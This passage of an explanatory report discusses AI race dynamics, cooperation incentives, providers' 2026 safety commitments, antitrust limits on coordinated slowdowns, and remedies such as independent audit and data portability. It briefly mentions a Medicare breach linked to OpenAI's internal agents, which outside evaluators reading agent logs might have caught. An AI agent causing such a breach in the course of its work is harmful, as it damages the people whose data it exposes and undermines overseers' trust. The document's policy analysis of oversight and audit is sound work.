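More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the risk in this table, but there are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. When μ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each team knows only its own.

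Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is the opposite of what competition authorities usually want. They also suggest that secrecy about capabilities could sometimes help, but warn that it makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their result doesn't justify keeping secrets from regulators, because the danger in the model comes from teams' knowledge of their own and one another's capabilities, and an agency can examine a provider's safeguards without adding to that knowledge.

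The model fits today's market only loosely. In it, a single race has one winner, and the losers can't hurt anybody. Real providers release new AI systems every few months, and several sell them at the same time, so a careless company in third place can still cause great harm. The model also leaves out customers, fines and courts, any of which might make neglecting safety more expensive.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a later model in which companies choose, over many rounds, between safe development and faster but unsafe development. Regulation improved the outcome only under some conditions. In long races, society could even do better if companies took more risks, because the benefits arrived sooner.

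### Why companies might cooperate, and what rivalry is good for

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful itself.

The table gives an invented example with two providers. Each entry is one provider's profit in billions of dollars.

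| | Rival takes its time | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider takes its time | 10 | 3 |
| Provider rushes | 12 | 6 |

The provider earns more by rushing, whether or not its rival rushes. The rival has the same incentive, so both rush and each earns $6 billion, when each could have earned $10 billion if neither had rushed. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI labs.

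Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies should gain a lot if all are careful (10), lose a lot if all rush (6), lose little by being careful alone (3) and gain little by rushing alone (12). The fifth is trust. If rushing alone earned $9 billion instead of $12 billion, the provider would take its time as long as it thought its rival was at least 75% likely to do the same. A regulator could also change the numbers. A $4 billion penalty for rushing would make taking its time the provider's better choice whatever the rival did.

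Drug companies, like AI companies, want to sell their products early. Askell and colleagues argue, roughly, that drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs too expensive for the companies that sell them. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete in other ways, as drug companies do to discover better medicines.

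The argument depends on how much a company gains by being first, which may be little, according to the paper. Later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the advantage of coming later is large enough, no company has much reason to rush.

Having rival providers also has advantages. Companies look for faults in one another's products. Amazon, which sells its own models, reported the weakness that led the US government to suspend Fable 5. A regulator can also compare providers. If one insists that a safety test takes six months and two others finish it in six weeks, the regulator has grounds to ask why. A single company that controlled all frontier models could decide alone what the models refuse to do and for whom. The European Union's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition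 Mitigates Risk*.

These benefits don't require providers to release models as fast as they can. If three providers had to pass the same tests before releasing a model, they could still look for faults in one another's models, and none could gain by skipping the tests.

### What providers promised in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

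The new policy closely resembles the version of the racing model in which every provider knows the others' capabilities and the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. It gives the least protection when several providers are equally capable. If all of them adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous their models became.

Anthropic has a serious reason for not wanting to pause alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's view that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider discussion it wants. An open letter in 2023 asked every AI company to pause for six months, and none did.

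However, a short pause may cost providers less than they fear. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and September 2026, yet its share of businesses in Ramp's data was the same in October as in September. This evidence covers only a few weeks, and OpenAI still had a new model to sell. A year-long pause could cost much more.

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators in each company, then coordination within the industry, and finally cooperation between countries. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google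 DeepMind endorsed versions of it within hours.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the evaluators would have continuing access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much as employees do. This would improve on tests of finished models. An evaluator who could read the logs of OpenAI's internal agents might have found the Medicare breach well before August.

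The value of the promise depends on details that a press announcement can't settle, such as whether the provider can dismiss the evaluator or must approve what it publishes. An evaluator under either constraint may learn a great deal and be unable to act on it. There are also too few evaluators that both the companies and the public trust. Amodei's example was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and ChinaTalk refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If METR evaluated every provider, its methods would probably miss the same problems at each one.

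Coordinating the pace of development is harder still, because the companies would need to measure it. On ChinaTalk, Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause. Two companies might agree to limit how much their models improve in six months. But a model can improve a lot at programming and very little at biology, so the companies would have to decide which of these counted.

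On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on powerful AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The small number of companies made it easy to get them all to sign, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In Bovens's terms, an auditor and a board committee could question a provider, but the accord gives nobody the power to penalise a provider that ignores them.

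The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has more power. The day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can sue companies that deceive their customers. For example, it could compare what a provider told businesses about its safeguards with the provider's own test results. Having few providers is a clear advantage here, because a few sets of demands would cover most of the market.

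### Incident reports, shared tests and release dates

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what providers can agree among themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. An agreement among providers to slow down could fall into that group, because they would be agreeing not to make or sell something.

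It therefore matters a great deal what the companies agree on.

| Form of cooperation | Example | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | One provider warns the others of a new way around safety filters | Very little |
| Agreeing on tests | All providers use the same test for help with biological weapons | Depends on who designs the test and whether newcomers can afford it |
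| Agreeing on release dates | No provider releases a stronger model before March | Customers wait longer for better models |

US antitrust authorities have been fairly permissive about companies sharing incident data. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this statement could be a model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents, but that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

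A provider that helps set the standard for shared tests could choose one that its own model passes and a rival's fails. Cooperation can also exclude other companies. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an opinion piece, cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of organisations exclusive access to a powerful model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The restriction kept the model away from criminals, but it also gave members a tool that their competitors couldn't buy.

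Agreements on release dates carry the most legal risk, and the amount of risk depends on the form of the agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its maker should pause work on it and tell other companies, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the danger was under control. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead discusses the legal risk of each.

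If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest option. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a law required the pause, the companies would be obeying it rather than conspiring, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near future. He also notes that firm commitments, checks and penalties make a privately agreed pause more likely to work, but also help to prove that an agreement exists.

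A good safety reason may not be a defence under antitrust law. Suppose a three-month delay would cost subscribers $30 million in lost benefits and lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm. But the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public. A court that followed this reasoning might refuse to count the $50 million. Felstead thinks judges could be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

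On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to the companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

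The subscribers may find it hard to show they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would probably have to identify a better model they would have had without the alleged agreement.

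Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics have sometimes treated these as one request, although the waiver would be much narrower.

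Officials were mostly sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet any company with a concern.

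The industry was also divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller provider Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Cohere competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

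Kanter and Lehane seem right about incident data. Their argument is weaker for a joint slowdown, which existing law may well forbid. Companies also lack clear official guidance on the cases in between. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to AI Central. One research group suggested that new guidelines should reassure companies that do joint research with a market share under 25%. This would do little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which each have more than 25% by Menlo's figures.

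A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, report that the department relaunched this service on 8 July and, less than a month later, withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. A favorable letter wouldn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

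### Five remedies

Governments can also change the market itself or the conditions under which providers operate. The main proposals address different problems.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merger and partnership review | Who owns or influences providers | Could block a useful rescue or merger |
| Portability and interoperability | What customers lose by leaving | Spreads sensitive data more widely |
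| Independent audit | What outsiders know about safety | Needs scarce experts and access to secrets |
| Public computing capacity | Who can test and train models | Billions of dollars |
| Designation as critical infrastructure | Providers' duties to keep services running | Makes large providers harder to replace or suspend |

Merger review can stop the market from becoming more concentrated, but it can't create a new provider. Reviewing partnerships may matter more, because cloud companies own parts of the providers they compete with. AI Central puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27% and reports that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. An authority could limit what information such an investor receives about the provider's plans. But investors supply much of the money for computing power, and strict limits might discourage them from investing. If a provider were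 about to fail, blocking its sale to a rival could leave its customers worse off.

Portability lets customers take their data with them, and interoperability lets products from different companies work together. A judge ordered both in September 2026 when she refused to break up Google's advertising business. According to The Legal 500, Google must connect its tools to an open industry standard and let publishers export their data, and outside monitors will check its compliance for six years. A similar rule for AI could require providers to hand over an agent's memory, logs and permissions in a form a rival's agent could read.

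Letting customers transfer their data between AI providers would weaken the kind of lock-in most likely to grow as agents spread, but it would give customers no new reason to leave a provider over harm to strangers. Each transfer would also give another company a copy of shoppers' complaints and addresses, which someone could steal.

Independent audit is the most direct remedy for safety failures, since customers and regulators mostly lack information about them. The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. Suppose a proper audit takes 20 specialists three months, and each provider releases a major model every two months. Auditing one provider would then take 30 full-time specialists, and auditing three would take 90. A less thorough audit would need fewer specialists but might reassure everyone about an unsafe model.

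Public computing capacity would make auditors less dependent on providers. A public centre with a budget of $1 billion a year would have about 6% of what Anthropic spends yearly on computing and infrastructure, based on its spending in the first half of 2026. The centre couldn't keep up with frontier providers, but it could let universities and government testers examine open-weight models and repeat some of the providers' experiments. A government that wanted to train its own frontier model would have to spend far more. It would also become another competitor in frontier development, though perhaps one under less pressure to move quickly.

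A government could designate AI providers as critical infrastructure because hospitals, banks and public agencies could come to depend on them. The law could then require backup systems, stronger security and advance notice before a provider withdrew a model. However, a provider that expected the government to rescue it would have less to fear from its mistakes, and smaller rivals would find the cost of complying hardest to bear. A government could reduce these problems by requiring each designated provider to plan for its own closure, as large banks must. The plan might let a cloud company run the provider's older models for a few months while customers moved elsewhere.
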